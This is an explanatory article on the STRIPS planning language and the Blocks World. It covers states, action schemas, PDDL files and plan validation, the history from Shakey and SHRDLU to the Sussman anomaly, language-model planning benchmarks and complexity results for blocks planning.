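# STRIPS and the Blocks World as Tests of Planning and Reasoning

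## How STRIPS describes a planning problem, with blocks as the example

STRIPS is a formal language for describing planning problems, in which a person, robot or program must find a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. For each action, a STRIPS description lists which facts must be true beforehand and which facts the action changes. The language is named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planning program from 1970–71. The best-known STRIPS example is the Blocks World, in which a hand restacks labelled blocks on a table, one at a time, into a required arrangement.

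In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux grant that the domain has little practical use of its own. No other example has appeared as often in writing on AI planning since the 1960s, and they attribute this popularity to the domain's clarity. Researchers first used it to study planning programs and, since the early 2020s, have also used it to study language models.

A problem with three blocks can illustrate the whole STRIPS language. Block C is on block A, and block B is alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

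```
Start              Goal

                    A
 C                  B
 A   B              C
```

Planning researchers know this problem as the Sussman anomaly, because of a trap in the order of its two goals.

### Atoms, states and goals

An atom is a single fact about named objects. The usual description of the Blocks World needs five kinds. The atom on(C,A) means C sits directly on A, and ontable(B) means B stands on the table. The atom holding(C) means the hand is holding C, and handempty means it is holding nothing. The atom clear(B) means no block is on top of B and B is not in the hand.

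A state is the set of atoms true at one moment, and every atom outside the set is false. The start of the example is this state:

on(C,A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty

Since clear(A) is missing, A is not clear. A state has no room for "perhaps" or "unknown".

With three blocks there are 16 possible atoms, and so 65,536 possible sets of them. Only 22 of those sets describe physically possible situations, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with it holding a block. The definition of a state allows the others too, even a set that contains both on(A,B) and on(B,A), which would put each block on top of the other. Impossible states are unreachable only because the start state is possible and no action leads from a possible state to an impossible one, so whoever writes the actions has to get them right.

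The atom clear(B) is needed even though it could be worked out by checking that no block is on B and that the hand is not holding it. In the simplest form of STRIPS, a condition can only require that an atom is present, not that one is absent. The absence of any block on B therefore needs its own atom, which the actions have to keep up to date.

A goal is a list of atoms that must be true at the end, in the example on(A,B) and on(B,C). The list usually describes much less than a full state, and every state that contains the listed atoms satisfies the goal. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) uses this same problem to show how the rest of the state can follow from the goal. C is below both other blocks, so it must be on the table, and A is above both, so it must be clear. With only three blocks, a single state satisfies the goal. If there is also a block D that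 the goal does not mention, four states satisfy it: D can be on the table, on A, under C or in the hand.

### Actions and the rule for change

An action schema is a general pattern such as unstack(x,y), which means "lift block x off block y". Replacing its variables with specific objects gives an action, such as unstack(C,A). Much of the literature calls the schema "lifted" and the action "grounded".

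Each action has three lists of atoms. Its preconditions must be true before anyone can take the action. The action makes the atoms on its add list true and those on its delete list false.

The formal version needs little more than this. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, defines a problem as four things: a finite set of atoms, a finite set of actions, an initial state and a goal. Write s for a state and a for an action. The action is legal in s if all its preconditions are in s, and taking it produces the new state

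result(s, a) = (s − delete list of a) + add list of a

where the minus sign means "remove these atoms" and the plus sign means "put these in". A plan is a sequence of actions. It is a valid plan if each action is legal when its turn comes and the last state contains every atom of the goal.

Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, in *On the Complexity of Domain-Independent Planning*, apply an action's deletions before its additions, as in the formula above, while Bylander applies the additions first. The order could matter only if an atom were on both the add list and the delete list of the same action. Bylander's definition rules out such actions by requiring an action's effects to be consistent with one another. For blocks, the two formulas always give the same result.

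Both papers also allow a precondition that some atom be false. This is convenient but adds no expressive power, as long as actions have delete lists. Erol and colleagues prove this by giving every kind of atom an opposite and rewriting the actions so that whenever one becomes true, the other becomes false. An action can then require the opposite to be true instead of requiring the original atom to be false. In the Blocks World, clear already means that nothing is on a block, and handempty means that the hand holds nothing, so none of the actions needs a negative precondition.

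### The four standard actions

Erol and colleagues take their four blocks actions from Nils Nilsson's 1980 account, and the same actions appear in *4 Op-blocks world*, a file from the 2000 planning competition. Two actions lift a block and two set it down. Each pair has one action for the table and one for another block, because different atoms change in the two cases.

| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
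|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x): lift x from the table | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| put-down(x): set x on the table | holding(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
| stack(x,y): set x on y | holding(x), clear(y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty |
| unstack(x,y): lift x off y | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |

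In every row the delete list is the same as the list of preconditions, which is a peculiarity of this domain. In general, an action may have an atom as a precondition without deleting it. For example, a door must be open before someone walks through it, and it is still open afterwards.

The rows also come in pairs that undo each other. Put-down(x) restores exactly the atoms that pick-up(x) removed, and stack(x,y) does the same for unstack(x,y). No legal action in the Blocks World can therefore make a solvable problem unsolvable. A planner that has made a poor choice can always undo it, though its plan will be longer.

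Picking up a block deletes clear(x), even though nothing is on top of a block in the hand. If it didn't, holding(A) and clear(A) would both be true after pick-up(A). Those are the preconditions of stack(A,A), so the hand could legally stack A on itself.

### The same rules in PDDL

Planning programs read all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which has been the standard file format since 1998. Drew McDermott and colleagues designed it for the first International Planning Competition, a recurring contest whose problems have become standard tests for planners. In PDDL the unstack schema can be written like this:

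```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?top) (on ?top ?under))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?top))
               (not (on ?top ?under))
               (clear ?under) (holding ?top)))
```

A question mark in front of a name marks a variable, which stands for an object. Here ?top is the block to lift and ?under is the block beneath it. PDDL combines the add list and the delete list under "effect" and marks the atoms to delete with "not".

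The four schemas and the five kinds of atom make up a domain file, which never changes. Each particular puzzle has a problem file of its own. For the three-block example it would be:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

The order of the atoms after "init" has no meaning, since a state is a set. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) scramble the atoms so that facts about the same tower are far apart in the file. A person or model reading such a file has to trace each tower from one atom to the next to find out which blocks are in the way.

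### The three-block problem, step by step

The first action of the plan is unstack(C,A). Its preconditions are on(C,A), clear(C) and handempty, and all three are in the start state, so the action is legal. The delete list removes the same three atoms. What remains is ontable(A), ontable(B) and clear(B). The add list then puts in holding(C) and clear(A). The new state has five atoms:

ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), holding(C), clear(A)

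The atoms ontable(B) and clear(B) are on neither list, so the formula carries them over without anyone having to specify that B stays where it was. The other five actions work the same way.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack(C,A) | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C) |
| 2 | put-down(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
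| 3 | pick-up(B) | ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C), holding(B) |
| 4 | stack(B,C) | on(B,C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
| 5 | pick-up(A) | on(B,C), ontable(C), clear(B), holding(A) |
| 6 | stack(A,B) | on(A,B), on(B,C), ontable(C), clear(A), handempty |

The last state contains on(A,B) and on(B,C), so the plan is valid.

### How a program checks a plan

Checking a plan requires only the bookkeeping shown in the last table, which a plan validator does automatically. The usual validator is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004. It starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, tests the preconditions against the current state, then applies the add and delete lists. A plan can fail in two ways.

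Suppose someone forgets to put C down and writes unstack(C,A), pick-up(B), stack(B,C), pick-up(A), stack(A,B). Step 1 is legal. Step 2 requires clear(B), ontable(B) and handempty. The first two are true, but handempty is false because the hand still holds C. The validator rejects the plan at step 2 and reports handempty as the missing precondition, regardless of the later steps.

A plan can also be invalid because it does not reach the goal, even if every action in it is legal. The sequence unstack(C,A), put-down(C), pick-up(A), stack(A,B) is legal and makes on(A,B) true, but it leaves B on the table, so the final state lacks on(B,C), which the goal requires.

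*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes this kind of checking as a separate task. The model is given a problem and a proposed plan and must determine whether the plan is valid. If the plan is invalid, the model must name either the first illegal action and at least one of its unmet preconditions, or at least one part of the goal that the plan leaves undone. In one worked example, the plan lifts a yellow block off a red one and then tries to pick the yellow block up again. All three preconditions of pick-up fail: the yellow block is not clear, it is not on the table, and the hand is not empty.

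Rejecting a plan because of an illegal step is a convention that not every author follows. Under Bylander's definition, an action whose preconditions fail has no effect, and the plan continues. If an extra pick-up(B) is inserted right after unstack(C,A) in the correct six-action plan, the plan still solves the problem by Bylander's definition, but VAL rejects it. The difference is mathematically harmless, because deleting the actions that had no effect always leaves a legal plan, but it affects how language models are scored, since their plans may contain such actions. PlanBench uses VAL, as do Bohnet and colleagues, so both count any plan with an illegal action as a failure.

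### The older version with one action

Many papers, especially older ones, describe the Blocks World without a hand. The only kind of action is move(x,y,z), which takes block x from y and puts it on z. In a typical version, from the teaching notes *The Blocks World*, the preconditions are on(x,y), clear(x) and clear(z). The action adds on(x,z) and clear(y), and deletes on(x,y) and clear(z).

If z can be the table, these rules make the table "not clear" as soon as the first block is put there, so no other block can follow. Gupta and Nau make an exception for the table in their definition, while Bylander writes separate actions for moves to and from the table. The version with four actions avoids the problem because ontable is a different kind of atom from on, and nothing requires the table to be clear.

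One move equals two actions, because unstack or pick-up lifts the block and stack or put-down sets it down. Gupta and Nau solve the three-block problem in three moves, putting C on the table, B on C, and A on B. The plan above does the same in six actions, so anyone comparing plan lengths across papers has to check whether each length is in moves or actions. The two-to-one ratio fails when a plan can end with a block still in the hand. If the goal were only clear(A), a single unstack(C,A) would achieve it, whereas the older version would still need one full move.

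The choice of version also affects how many actions a planning program has to consider. A move names up to three objects, and Bylander counts b³ − b² different moves for b blocks. In the four-action version, each action names at most two objects, and the total is 2b². Both formulas give 18 for three blocks, but for 100 blocks they give 990,000 and 20,000 respectively.

### What the description leaves out

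Planning researchers call problems of this kind classical planning problems. The name covers a set of strong assumptions.

The planner has complete knowledge of the initial state and of what every action does. Each action has a fixed outcome, so unstack(C,A) always leaves C in the hand. A single agent takes one action at a time. Only its actions change the state, so the blocks stay where they are between steps.

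The last assumption is built into the update formula, which keeps every atom that is not on the action's lists. Without this assumption, a description in ordinary logic would need a statement for each pair of an action and a fact that the action leaves unchanged. For example, it would have to state that lifting C does not move B, and that lifting C does not put anything on B.

The Blocks World adds its own simplifications. Gupta and Nau stipulate a table large enough for all the blocks. The atoms don't record where on the table a block stands, so swapping two towers from left to right doesn't change the state. Blocks have no weight, and towers can be any height. These assumptions remove what would be the hard parts for a real robot arm and leave only the problem of choosing and ordering actions, which can still be very hard.

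### Valid plans, optimal plans and the systems that write them

A valid plan can be longer than necessary. The earlier four-action sequence ended with A on B and B still on the table. Adding unstack(A,B), put-down(A), pick-up(B), stack(B,C), pick-up(A) and stack(A,B) makes it a valid plan, but it then takes ten actions to solve a problem that can be solved in six.

A valid plan is optimal if no shorter valid plan exists. The shortest plan for the three-block problem has six actions, because all three blocks have to move and each needs one action to lift it and one to set it down. A and B have to move because they start on the table, but A must end on B and B must end on C. C has to move because it sits on A, and the hand can lift only a clear block.

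More general definitions assign each action a number, such as the time it takes, and ask for the plan with the lowest total. PlanBench does this in one of its tasks by declaring that every blocks action takes one minute, so the plan that takes the least time is also the one with the fewest actions. Bohnet and colleagues measure how far a valid plan falls short of optimal by dividing its extra length by the optimal length. The ten-action plan has four more actions than the optimal six, a gap of about 67%.

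In satisficing planning, any valid plan counts as a success, whatever its length. In one PlanBench example, the goal is to put an orange block on a red one, and only a yellow block is in the way. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, then unnecessarily moved the red block from a blue one to the table as well. Its plan had six actions where four would do, so it is correct if the task is to find any valid plan, but not if it is to find the shortest one.

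A classical planner, such as the widely used Fast Downward, is a program that searches for a plan from a formal problem description, usually in PDDL. Satisficing planners, such as LAMA, give up the guarantee of a shortest plan for speed. Others guarantee an optimal plan if they finish, but they may run out of time or memory first. A classical planner applies the same preconditions and lists as the validator while it searches, so any plan it returns is valid unless the program has a bug.

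A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Neither has the rules of the Blocks World built in, so both are given the rules as text with the problem. They return text, which may or may not be a valid plan. Bohnet and colleagues give the model the PDDL files and one solved example. The main PlanBench prompts are in plain English, with sentences such as "I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time." A program then has to turn the English answer back into formal actions before VAL can check it. The PlanBench researchers ask for one action per line to make this easier, and they count an answer as wrong if the program cannot extract a plan from it.

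## Where STRIPS and the Blocks World came from

The STRIPS language came from a project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in which a robot drove between rooms and pushed boxes. The Blocks World came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where researchers used it to study vision, language and problem solving. Planning papers of the 1970s combined the two. Researchers had no standard test sets then, so the evidence about planning methods consisted of working programs and individual problems on which they failed.

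### The frame problem

*STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes SRI's robot, Shakey, as a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. It was named Shakey because the camera shook whenever the robot moved.

Shakey's first planner was QA3, a theorem prover by Cordell Green. Green's method treated planning as a kind of proof. Each fact included the name of the state in which it held, so at(robot,A,s0) meant that the robot was at place A in the initial state s0. Under one axiom, if the robot is at x in state s, then it is at y in the state go(x,y,s), which results from going from x to y. To get the robot to C, QA3 had to prove that some state existed in which the robot was at C. The proof produced such a state, go(A,C,s0), whose name also gave the plan, which was to go from A to C.

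This axiom gives the robot's new position but leaves open where everything else is. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note from before their own program was finished, complain that Green's system needed special axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged. One of them would be:

If object u is at x in state s, then u is still at x after the robot goes from y to z.

The prover also had to apply such axioms again after every action, for each fact that mattered later. In the three-block problem, it would need two extra proof steps, one for lifting C and one for putting it down, to establish that B is still on the table. It would need two more to establish that B is still clear.

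Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, shows that listing what each action changes and assuming that the rest stays the same can fail. In his example, a box B1 is at position B and a second box, B2, is on top of it. Someone listing the effects of pushing B1 would include the new positions of B1 and the robot. But the description of the room may also contain the statement that B2 is at position B, derived from the other two facts. The push makes that statement false too, but the list would not include this change.

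Raphael adds that the frame problem, like chess, needs a practical solution because the straightforward method is usually worthless. He imagines a robot that knows 1,000 facts and has six sensible actions in every situation. Looking four actions ahead produces about 1,000 situations, and describing each in full would take a million facts. SRI's new computer had fewer than 200,000 words of main memory. If each action changes about three facts, storing only the changes takes about 3,000 entries, but the program then has to track which original facts still hold.

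### The STRIPS program

In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) used logic to describe individual states but not to describe change. A separate procedure computed the next state from an add list and a delete list, leaving everything else unchanged. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson call this rule the "STRIPS assumption" and consider it arguably their main technical contribution in that work. At the time, they were frustrated by how hard it was to express "nothing else changes" in logic, and they needed a planner that worked.

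In STRIPS, a state was a "world model" and an action was an "operator". A world model was a set of formulas in first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". It could contain simple facts, such as AT(BOX1,b), and general laws, such as that no object is in two places at once. STRIPS used QA3.5, an improved version of Green's prover, only to check whether the goal or an action's preconditions followed from a given world model, not to reason from one world model to the next.

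This is the description of pushing object k from m to n, where ATR gives the position of the robot:

```
push(k, m, n)
  Precondition:  ATR(m) and AT(k, m)
  Delete list:   ATR(m), AT(k, m)
  Add list:      ATR(n), AT(k, n)
```

The search method came from the General Problem Solver (GPS), an earlier program that Fikes knew well from his time at Carnegie Mellon University. GPS looked for a difference between the current state and the goal, chose an action that would reduce it, and treated that action's preconditions as a new goal. In the STRIPS program, the difference was an unfinished proof. The prover tried to derive the goal from the current world model, and when it could not finish, the program looked for an action whose add list would let the proof continue.

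Fikes and Nilsson illustrate this with a robot at location a and three boxes at locations b, c and d. The goal is for all three boxes to be in the same place.

1. The prover fails to derive the goal. One of the unfinished lines of proof would succeed if BOX2 and BOX3 were at b, where BOX1 already is.
2. The add list of push contains AT(k,n), so pushing BOX2 to b would help. For that, BOX2 and the robot have to be in the same place, and this becomes a subgoal.
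3. BOX2 is at c and the robot is not, so the program selects goto(a,c). The robot is at a, which is all that this action requires.
4. The program applies goto(a,c) and push(BOX2,c,b), and then tries to prove the original goal from the new world model. BOX3 is still missing, and the same procedure yields goto(b,d) and push(BOX3,d,b).

Green's prover had not managed to solve this version of the problem. It had solved a simpler one that needed only two actions.

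For a harder test, Fikes and Nilsson described a corridor with four rooms, three boxes and a light switch out of the robot's reach. They gave the program three tasks.

| Task | Actions in the plan | Total time (seconds) | Time spent proving theorems (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | 6 | 113.1 | 83.0 |
| Push three boxes together | 4 | 66.0 | 49.6 |
| Go to a place in another room | 5 | 123.0 | 104.9 |

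The program solved all three, though proving theorems took between 73% and 85% of the time. In the plan for the light, the robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs onto it a second time and turns on the light. Without the unnecessary first climb, the plan would have four actions. Fikes and Nilsson attribute the detour to their search, which tended to follow one line of actions as far as it could before trying another. Shakey could not climb boxes or operate switches, so it could not have carried out this plan.

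When Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from the planner's prediction. Fikes and Nilsson therefore added a program that worked out which facts the remaining actions depended on at each point in the plan. After each action, it checked these sets of facts, starting from the end of the plan, so the robot could skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If no set held, the program called for a new plan.

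Today's STRIPS language keeps the three lists but drops most of the logic. A planner now checks a precondition by looking up an atom in the state, whereas the original program had to prove a formula from its world model. An atom missing from the state now counts as false. In the original program, a fact missing from the world model was only unproved, so the program could establish that nothing was on a box only if its formulas implied it.

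Fikes and Nilsson also had to deal with derived facts of the kind that worried Raphael. They treated some kinds of fact, such as positions, as primitive, and only these had to appear on delete lists. The program stored each derived fact with the primitive facts that justified it. Before using "BOX1 is next to BOX2", for instance, it checked that the two positions justifying that fact were still in the world model.

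### Blocks at MIT

None of the three test tasks involves stacking. Blocks became famous in AI research through SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A user typed requests and questions in English about a simulated table of toy blocks, and SHRDLU answered the questions and moved the blocks with a simulated arm. Gupta and Nau point out that these blocks differed in size and colour and included pyramids. This variety suited a program that dealt with language, because a phrase such as "the big red block" is useful only when there are other blocks to distinguish it from.

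MIT's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, from the early 1970s, lists the "blocks world" robotics environment and children's stories as the laboratory's two main subjects for experiments. The report describes both as better suited to the laboratory's studies than puzzles and games, although later planning researchers would treat the blocks as a puzzle. MIT also applied for funding from ARPA, the US defence research agency that also funded Shakey. The table of contents of that application, the *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, has separate headings for computer vision inside and outside the Blocks World.

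The proposal also has a heading for HACKER, Gerald Sussman's program, which brought work on the Blocks World closer to planning. HACKER wrote small programs for moving blocks, ran them, and repaired them when they failed. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) presents it as a model of how practice improves a skill. HACKER kept its procedures in a library and wrote a new one when none fit the problem.

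Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report*, describes a hand that lifts one block at a time. The only action, PUTON, puts one block on another. The blocks still have sizes, and one block can support two others if there is room. In one exercise, A and B both have to go on C. HACKER's first program puts A in the middle of C, because that is the most stable position, which leaves no space for B. The first repair pushes A aside, and a further repair puts A in the right position from the start.

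Later planning papers removed this geometry, along with the blocks' size, shape and colour. Each block had room on top for exactly one other. Gupta and Nau base their version, in which a single action moves a block, on a 1974 paper by David Warren and Nilsson's 1980 textbook *Principles of Artificial Intelligence*.

The origin of the four-action version, which uses pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack, is less clear. Nilsson's textbook is a better candidate than Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 paper, and Erol and colleagues cite the textbook for all four actions. Papers sometimes mistakenly credit the 1971 paper, and the two could easily be confused because Nilsson co-wrote it. The 1971 paper's three test tasks use none of the four actions. They use two ways of going somewhere, pushing an object, passing through a door, climbing onto a box, climbing off it and turning on a light. It is uncertain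 whether Nilsson devised the four actions himself or took them from earlier work.

### The Sussman anomaly

The three-block problem became the standard example used to argue against planners that pursue one goal at a time. It is named after Sussman because he popularized it, but Gupta and Nau credit Allen Brown with proposing it, citing a paper by Richard Waldinger.

With C on A at the start, a planner can take the two goals, on(A,B) and on(B,C), in either order.

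Suppose the planner begins with the goal on(A,B). It has to free A first, so it moves C from A to the table, then stacks A on B. But to achieve on(B,C), the hand has to lift B, which is now under A, so the planner has to undo on(A,B).

```
After on(A,B)      After on(B,C)

                    B
 A                  C
 B   C              A
```

If the planner begins with on(B,C), it can immediately pick up B and stack it on C, because both are clear. But C is still on A, so A is at the bottom of a tower of three. Freeing A requires taking B off C, which undoes on(B,C).

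STRIPS runs into this problem because it selects an action when something on the action's add list would help with the goal. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that this is only a rule of thumb, since it ignores the delete lists. Judged by its add list alone, stacking B on C is progress, but it also deletes clear(C), which the hand needs in order to lift C off A.

A planner can still recover from this mistake. The STRIPS program returned to the whole goal after each subgoal, so a planner of this type can detect that a goal is no longer true and achieve it again. If it begins with on(A,B), it can finish in ten actions. If it begins with on(B,C), it takes fourteen: two to put B on C, four to put B and C on the table, two to put A on B, two to take A off again, and four to build the tower properly. The shortest plan has six actions. Nau (1993) attributes interest in the problem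 mainly to the quality of the best plan that earlier procedures could find for it.

HACKER handled conflicts between goals differently. It marked each goal it achieved as protected, and any action that would destroy a protected goal caused an error. In one of Sussman's exercises, HACKER has to build the tower of A on B on C. It first writes a program that puts A on B and then B on C. This fails because B cannot move without disturbing A, so HACKER reverses the two steps. The new program works if the blocks start separately on the table.

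The same report contains another exercise that starts with C on A and B beside them, but its only goal is to put A on B. If someone combined this start with the goal of building the tower, HACKER's repaired program would fail too, and reordering the goals, which fixes the first bug, would not help. The program would put B on C and protect that goal, and then it could not clear A without breaking the protection.

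Tate (1975) points out that both programs assume they can solve a list of goals one after another, trying a different order if the first fails. The STRIPS program also assumes that it can make all of an action's preconditions true immediately before the action. The six-action plan does not fit this pattern. Its first action clears A and its fifth picks A up, but the actions in between put C down and stack B on C. The work for on(A,B) therefore comes partly before and partly after the work for on(B,C).

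One way to produce such a plan is to insert new actions into an existing one. *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (Waldinger 1981, first appeared in 1977) proposes making a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve the second as well. For on(A,B), the plan is unstack(C,A), put-down(C), pick-up(A), stack(A,B). Adding pick-up(B) and stack(B,C) at the end would not work, because A is on B by then. Inserting them just before pick-up(A) produces the six-action plan.

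In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (1975), Earl Sacerdoti, who had worked on the Shakey project, represents a plan as a partial ordering of actions. Some actions must come before others, but the rest of the order is left open, so the planner does not have to fix the order of subgoals early.

The three-block problem shows how this helps. The planner has to move C to the table, put B on C and put A on B. The hand cannot lift a block that has another block on it, so C has to move before B goes on it, and B has to go on C before A goes on B. Only one order satisfies both constraints, and the planner finds it without building anything it must later take apart.

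Tate (1983), in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN*, regards Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, as the root of all later work on hierarchical planners that leave the order of actions open, including his own program, NONLIN. A problem with three blocks thus helped to change how planners represented plans, even though Gupta and Nau later proved that this kind of conflict is not what makes the Blocks World hard. A single failure is enough to show that planning for each goal separately does not always give the shortest plan, but it does not show how often such conflicts occur.

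### Lifschitz's objection and its repair

The STRIPS language itself had a flaw. When an action was applied, everything on neither its add list nor its delete list carried over unchanged. This rule is safe for atoms if the lists are right, but the original program applied it to formulas of any kind. Vladimir Lifschitz showed in *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987) that a formula could then remain in the world model after it had become false.

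For example, BOX1 is at b, and the world model also contains the true formula "BOX1 is not at c". When the robot pushes BOX1 from b to c, the push action's delete list removes AT(BOX1,b) and its add list adds AT(BOX1,c). The negative formula is on neither list, so it stays in the model and contradicts AT(BOX1,c). In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover could then "prove" that the light is on.

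In their 1970 note, Nilsson and Fikes had tried to prevent contradictions with a broader deletion rule. It removed every formula that contained an atom from the delete list, or a more general version of such an atom. They accepted that this might remove more than necessary because they wanted to guarantee consistency. In the example, the rule keeps the false statement "BOX1 is not at c", because that formula mentions c and the deleted atom mentions b. It also removes the true law that no object is in two places at once, because the law covers all objects and places, including BOX1 and b. A careful author could avoid the problem by deleting every statement about the position of BOX1, but the rules did not require this.

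In its simplest form, Lifschitz's repair treated atoms differently from other formulas. Atoms can change, and the lists must account for every atom that an action makes false. Any other formula may appear in a world model only if it is true in every possible state of the world. This rule allows the law about places, which no push can make false, but excludes "BOX1 is not at c." Lifschitz proved that under these conditions every statement in a world model is true after any legal sequence of actions, if the initial model and the action descriptions are correct.

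Fikes and Nilsson later agreed that their original solution to the frame problem was "vague and flawed", and credited Lifschitz with a satisfactory account. Today's STRIPS language avoids the difficulty by allowing only atoms in a state.

### ADL and PDDL

The restriction to atoms and fixed lists makes some ordinary actions awkward to describe, such as pushing the box in Raphael's example. If box B2 is on box B1, pushing B1 moves both, but if nothing is on B1, only B1 moves. An action with a fixed add list can't cover both cases, so each case needs a separate action.

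Edwin Pednault's Action Description Language (ADL), from the late 1980s, allows effects that depend on the situation. It also allows effects on every object that meets a condition, and preconditions with "or", "not" and "for all". In the notation that planners use today, the additional effect of pushing a box looks like this:

```
(forall (?u)
  (when (on ?u ?box)
        (and (not (at ?u ?from))
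             (at ?u ?to))))
```

Anything directly on the box therefore moves with it from the old position to the new one. The same device solves the problem with the table in the one-action Blocks World, because putting a block on z makes z "not clear" only when z is not the table. ADL still treats everything else as unchanged, so it can express these effects without bringing back Green's extra axioms.

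By the 1990s there were many planners, and research groups often wrote problems in their own notations. This made it laborious to run two planners on the same problem, and hard to know whether both had received the same one. PDDL fixed this for the 1998 competition by giving all the planners one input language. Its basic part was the STRIPS language, and the features of ADL were optional extensions.

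A domain file declares which of these features it uses, so that a planner can check whether it supports them. The four-action file from the 2000 competition, *4 Op-blocks world*, lists only one requirement, ":strips".

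## What has been proved about the difficulty of stacking blocks

The Sussman anomaly exposed weaknesses in particular planning programs. In the early 1990s, researchers turned to the more general question of how much work even the best program must do to find a plan. They proved that finding a plan can be extremely hard for STRIPS problems in general but is easy in the Blocks World. Finding an optimal plan is hard even in the Blocks World.

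### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory describes how the work of solving problems grows with their size. A type of problem is solvable in polynomial time if some program always solves it within a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, but 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Theorists therefore treat polynomial time as the dividing line between easy and hard problems.

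NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this blocks problem have a plan of at most 20 moves?" is in NP because such a plan is itself the evidence, and a plan validator can check it quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Theorists generally assume that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem.

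PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of them are called PSPACE-complete, and theorists assume that they are harder than NP-complete problems.

All of these labels describe the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if most of the examples people meet in practice are easy.

### Planning in general

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has specific objects in place of variables.

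One half of the proof shows that a modest amount of memory is enough. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. Such a plan may be too long to store, but a program can try every state as a possible halfway point and test each half in the same way. Each halving adds only one more state to store, and after about n halvings, only single actions are left to test. This method takes an enormous amount of time.

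The other half shows that STRIPS actions can imitate a computer. Bylander used a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Atoms record the symbol at each position on the tape and what the machine is about to do, and three actions carry out each of its steps. The resulting planning problem has a plan exactly when the machine accepts its input. A fast planner for all STRIPS problems could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

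The problem remains provably difficult even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, counting both added and deleted atoms. The table combines results from Bylander and from Erol and colleagues.

| Restriction on the problem | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions and two effects per action | PSPACE-complete |
| No delete lists | NP-complete |
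| No delete lists and no negative preconditions | Polynomial time |
| One effect per action and no negative preconditions | Polynomial time |
| At most one precondition per action and a fixed limit on the number of goals | Polynomial time |
| No preconditions | Polynomial time |

Without delete lists, an atom that has become true stays true, so a plan never needs more actions than there are atoms.

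The four standard blocks actions satisfy none of the restrictions that guarantee polynomial-time planning. Each has a delete list and at least four effects. Bylander found another description of the Blocks World that qualifies. It uses atoms such as off(A,B), which means that A is not on B. Moving A from B to the table makes this atom true, and moving A from the table onto B makes it false. Each action therefore has a single effect, but a block can no longer move directly from one tower to another.

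When each action has one effect and no negative preconditions, a planner only needs to consider plans that first make atoms true and then make atoms false. In Bylander's version of the Blocks World, this means taking every tower apart and then building the required ones, a strategy he calls "unimaginative, but robust".

### How many arrangements there are

Finding a plan might seem difficult because blocks can be arranged in so many ways. When the hand is empty, an arrangement is a way of dividing labelled blocks into towers, where the order within each tower matters but the order of the towers does not. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the number of arrangements for each number of blocks in entry *A000262 Number of "sets of lists"*.

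Four blocks, for example, have 73 arrangements:

- 24 with all four in one tower
- 24 with a tower of three and a single block
- 12 with two towers of two
- 12 with one tower of two and two single blocks
- 1 with every block on the table

*Exploring and Searching the State Space* (2018), a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, gives higher totals for three, four and five blocks because it includes states in which the hand holds a block. With five blocks, the hand can hold any one while the other four are in any of their 73 arrangements, which adds 365 states to the 501 with an empty hand. The same calculation gives the larger total for ten blocks.

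| Blocks | Arrangements with the hand empty | All reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 | 73 | 125 |
| 5 | 501 | 866 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 104,906,621 |

A large set of blocks has too many arrangements for a program to examine them all, but a planner can find a plan without doing so. Similarly, ten playing cards can be in 3,628,800 different orders, but a person can sort them in a minute without trying each one.

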